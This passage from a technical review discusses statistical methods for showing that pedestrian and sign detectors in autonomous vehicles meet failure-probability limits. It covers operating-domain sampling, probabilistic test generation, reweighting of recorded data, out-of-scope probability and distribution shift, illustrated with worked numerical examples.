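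Herd and colleagues tested a YOLOv12 detector on 10,000 images from BDD100K, a large dataset of driving scenes. It found 65.3% of the 24,650 people in them. The rate was 65.0% in clear daylight and 58% on rainy nights, but in fog at dawn or dusk the detector found only 5 of 22 people. The overall average hides this weakness. Weighting the results by situation also gives 65.3%, because the weights are the frequencies of the situations in the same images. The weighted estimate has 21 times the variance, about what one would expect from 1,150 people instead of 24,650. Correcting for an unrepresentative dataset would require the frequencies in operation, which the program can collect while the car drives.

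Each added condition multiplies the number of situations, so ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024, many of which will have little or no data. By default, the program gives an untested situation an expected failure probability of one half. In the running example, one such situation that makes up 1 in 1,000 encounters would alone add 5 in 10,000 to the estimate, five times the limit. This default is cautious, but the estimate still leaves out any situation that nobody defined, as Herd and colleagues acknowledge.

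### A probability model of the operating domain

A team can also build a probability model of the ODD and generate test cases from it, instead of sorting existing data by condition. Wiesbrock starts from an ontology, a formal description of the things in a domain, their attributes and the relations between them. His example is a self-driving train that has to detect obstacles on the track. The ontology alone supports complete test sets. He adds the probability of each option so that test cases drawn from the model are also representative.

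Conditions that depend on each other cause difficulty. Suppose that 20% of encounters happen at night and 10% in fog. If the two are independent, 2% of encounters happen on foggy nights. If fog occurs only at night, the share is 10%. If a detector fails in 1 of 500 encounters on foggy nights, these encounters add 0.4 in 10,000 to its failure probability in the first case and 2 in 10,000 in the second. The separate frequencies of night and fog are therefore not enough to determine whether the detector meets the limit.

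Bayesian networks are the usual tool for such dependencies, but they need a probability for every combination of related conditions, and the tables become unmanageable for a whole ODD. In Wiesbrock's method, the engineer gives only the overall frequency of each option and describes each dependency as a function, such as temperature rising towards summer. An algorithm then computes a joint distribution that fits both. A team can use the same model to recalculate old test results or to check whether its training data are balanced.

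The generated test cases represent operation only if the model includes the right conditions at the right frequencies. If an engineer leaves out low sun, none of the generated cases will include it, however many there are. Randomly chosen encounters from real operation avoid this problem, but a team cannot collect them before the system operates.

### Reweighting recorded data

A team that already has a large recording can weight its encounters as in importance sampling. In the day and night example, each night encounter counts 0.20/0.02 = 10 times and each daytime encounter 0.80/0.98 ≈ 0.82 times. Among a million recorded encounters, the detector fails about 10 times by day and 20 times at night. The weighted count is 208, which gives the correct failure probability of about 2 in 10,000. Nearly all of that count comes from the 20 night failures, so the estimate is only about as precise as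 one from 100,000 representative encounters.

The calculation assumes that the recorded nights resemble the nights in operation. If the test cars drove at night only on well-lit main roads, the weights merely multiply the failures recorded on those roads. Separating lit from unlit streets would fix this error, but only if the recording contains unlit streets.

### The chance of leaving the operating domain

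A car may also leave the ODD. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) accounts for this possibility in a test of a stop-sign detector for German roads. The test must show with 99.99% confidence that the detector misses at most 0.2% of stop signs. If the car never leaves the ODD, the detector must miss fewer than 149 signs in a representative test on 100,000 images of stop signs.

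But the car might cross into France, or Germany might redesign its stop signs. Nobody can draw a representative sample of everything outside the domain, so Kläs and colleagues count every out-of-scope case as a failure. If o is the probability of being out of scope and p the failure probability within the domain, the total is at most

p(1 − o) + o

If o is 0.0005, p may be at most about 0.0015 instead of 0.002, which lowers the permitted number of misses to about 105. The same pessimism applies to wrong labels. If 1 label in 1,000 is wrong and every wrong label hides a miss, a car that never leaves the domain must produce fewer than 64 misses in the test.

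Test statistics alone cannot determine o. Kläs and colleagues propose to estimate it from data on where the fleet has driven and how often signs have changed, together with deliberately pessimistic expert judgement. Checking the car's satellite position can reduce o. If half of all out-of-scope cases occur abroad and the check catches 99% of those, o falls by almost half. More general out-of-scope detectors compare new images with the test images. A team can measure how often such a detector raises a false alarm, but not how often it catches a real case, because the team has no representative sample of real cases. Kläs and colleagues recommend using these detectors but leaving them out of the calculation.

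This method is demanding in the running example, where one out-of-scope pedestrian in 10,000 would use up the whole limit. If the team allows one out-of-scope pedestrian in 20,000, or one per 1,000 hours of driving, the limit within the domain falls to 0.5 in 10,000 and the failure-free test doubles to about 59,900 encounters.

### Scoring an error model in a new environment

Models of perception errors also depend on where their data came from. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, measure how well a model built in one environment, E, describes the system in another, E′. Their method uses three probabilities:

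- α is the chance that the data from E lead to a model that does not contain the true system.
- β is an upper bound on the probability that a run violates the requirement, for any system that the model contains.
- γ is the probability, given data from E′, that the system in E′ lies outside the model.

Peper and colleagues model the system as an interval Markov decision process, as Cleaveland and colleagues do. They divide the system's states into cells, place the system in each cell many times, and record what its perception network estimates. The counts give a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of each estimate in each cell. PRISM then calculates the lowest probability of success, 1 − β, that these intervals allow. The result for the original environment is a nested guarantee that, with confidence 1 − α, a run succeeds with probability at least 1 − β. However, the published algorithm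 divides α among the possible estimates in a cell but not among the cells, so the confidence applies to one cell at a time.

To score the model in E′, the researchers take four steps:

1. They record runs in E′ and count the estimates in each cell.
2. They add 1 to every count, which corresponds to a uniform prior. The result is a posterior distribution over the true probabilities in that cell.
3. A program draws many sets of probabilities from this distribution. The share of sets that lie entirely within the model's intervals is the score of the cell.
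4. The median score of all cells becomes 1 − γ.

As an example of the score, suppose a cell has two possible outcomes and the model allows a miss probability between 2% and 6%. If the detector misses 5 of 100 frames in E′, the posterior is Beta(6, 96), and 55% of it lies within that interval. If the detector misses 12 of the 100, less than 1% of the posterior lies there.

The corresponding theorem states that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system in E′ succeeds with probability at least 1 − β. It does not involve α, because the program compares the new data directly with the intervals. But the theorem requires the whole system to lie inside the model, and a median score cannot establish that, because up to half of the cells may score lower, even zero. Peper and colleagues prefer the median because cells with few new data would lower the minimum. Even a high minimum would not be enough, since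 576 independent cells with a score of 0.99 each would have only a 0.3% probability of all lying inside the model.

In their first case study, a simulated agent must come within 2 units of a target on a 12 by 12 map, in fewer than 100 steps and without touching two barriers. It knows its own position but receives noisy estimates of the target's. The model has 576 cells, with 200 estimates in each. At α = 0.05, the guaranteed probability of success ranged from 0.69 for the most distant start to 0.84 for the nearest. The researchers created new environments by shifting the estimates in one direction.

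| Environment | Runs that succeeded | Score, 1 − γ |
|---|---|---|
| Original (four datasets) | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Shifted by 2.45 | 50.5% | 0 |
| Shifted by 2.60 | 26.3% | 0 |
| Shifted by 3.00 | 2.5% | 0 |

All ten shifted environments scored 0, so the score separated them perfectly from the original. These were easy cases, though, since the agent failed in about half of the runs or more. Peper and colleagues left out all smaller shifts because they could not establish whether those environments were inside or outside the model. Moving a pedestrian detector from one city to another would probably cause a shift in this uncertain range. A score of 0 also does not prove that a system is unsafe, because a system can leave the intervals and still succeed.

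Getting both guarantees at once is hard even in the unchanged environment. A claim at 95% confidence needs a γ of at most 0.05, but the original system had a γ between 0.22 and 0.35. Lowering α widens the intervals, which raises the score but lowers the guaranteed probability of success. Smaller cells generally have the opposite effect. Reducing the cell width from 1 unit to 0.5 raised the guaranteed probability of success from 0.036 to 0.9998 and lowered the score from 0.46 to 0.41.

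The second case study uses the Mountain Car task with noisy images. The model has 1,008 cells with 100 images each. The guaranteed probability of reaching the goal within 200 steps was 0.9991 from two starting states. In one of them, the car is already near the top at full speed, about four steps from the goal. The researchers scored the model on 50 new runs with the same image noise and found the same trade-off between the guarantee and the score. They report no results from a shifted environment for this task, so the study does not show whether the score detects a change in real images. They name the size of the models and the amount of data needed for each cell as the main limitations.

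### Changes after the test

Even a representative test describes the system and the road only as they were at the time. Salay and colleagues designed their safety argument to limit the work needed after each retraining of the detector. A new detector affects only the miss rates per frame, so the hazard analysis and the condition frequencies can stay the same. The team still has to test the new version in every condition, because a network that improves at night may get worse by day.

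A change elsewhere in the car can raise the failure probability even if the detector stays the same. Suppose that the detector fails in 1 of 100,000 encounters with people in plain view and in 1 of 1,000 with people who step out from between parked cars. If people stepping out make up 5% of encounters, the overall failure probability is about 6 in 100,000. A new route planner that prefers narrow side streets might raise their share to 15%, and the failure probability would rise to about 16 in 100,000. A change can also lower the failure probability. Salay and colleagues mention a driving policy that avoids busy roads because the detector performs poorly there. In both cases, the old test results remain correct for each condition, but the weights given to the conditions are out of date.

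Clothing, vehicles and buildings also change over time, so Kläs and colleagues let the out-of-scope probability grow with time since the test. Herd and colleagues update their estimates during operation but give old and new evidence equal weight, so a long good record can hide a recent decline. If a fleet has 18 failures in its first 900,000 encounters and 20 in the next 100,000, its overall rate is 0.38 in 10,000, well within the limit, but its recent rate is 2 in 10,000.

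Counting only recent encounters avoids this but leaves less evidence. The zero-failure bound needs a window of 29,956 encounters, which is nearly three weeks of driving for the fleet of ten cars in the earlier example. The resulting bound describes an average over those weeks and can miss a change in the last few days.

### Stating the assumption so that someone can check it

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on software-controlled machines. In their account, a guarantee that holds for a model and its data also holds for the real system if the assumptions hold for the model and the real system together. One example is "no distribution shift", which means that observations in operation follow the same distribution as the data used to train and calibrate the model. They require assumptions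 to be falsifiable, and this one is, because a statistical test can reveal a shift.

Authors rarely state such assumptions about perception. In the survey's classification, 53.8% of the labels concerned how the system was modelled and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception, although safety was the most common type of guarantee. Li and colleagues ask authors to describe these conditions explicitly and test them. A good example in their survey is a guarantee that holds if at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. The running example has the same form, with at most four missed frames in any five.

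In the day and night example, the team could assume that at most 20% of encounters happen at night. They can check this with the car's clock, without labeling any images. With a sample of 1,000 encounters from separate drives, they can estimate the share to within about 2.5 percentage points. Similar checks work for rain, speed and road type. These checks cannot detect changes that the car does not record, such as a new fashion for dark reflective coats, so the team must also keep sampling random encounters from the road and having people label them.
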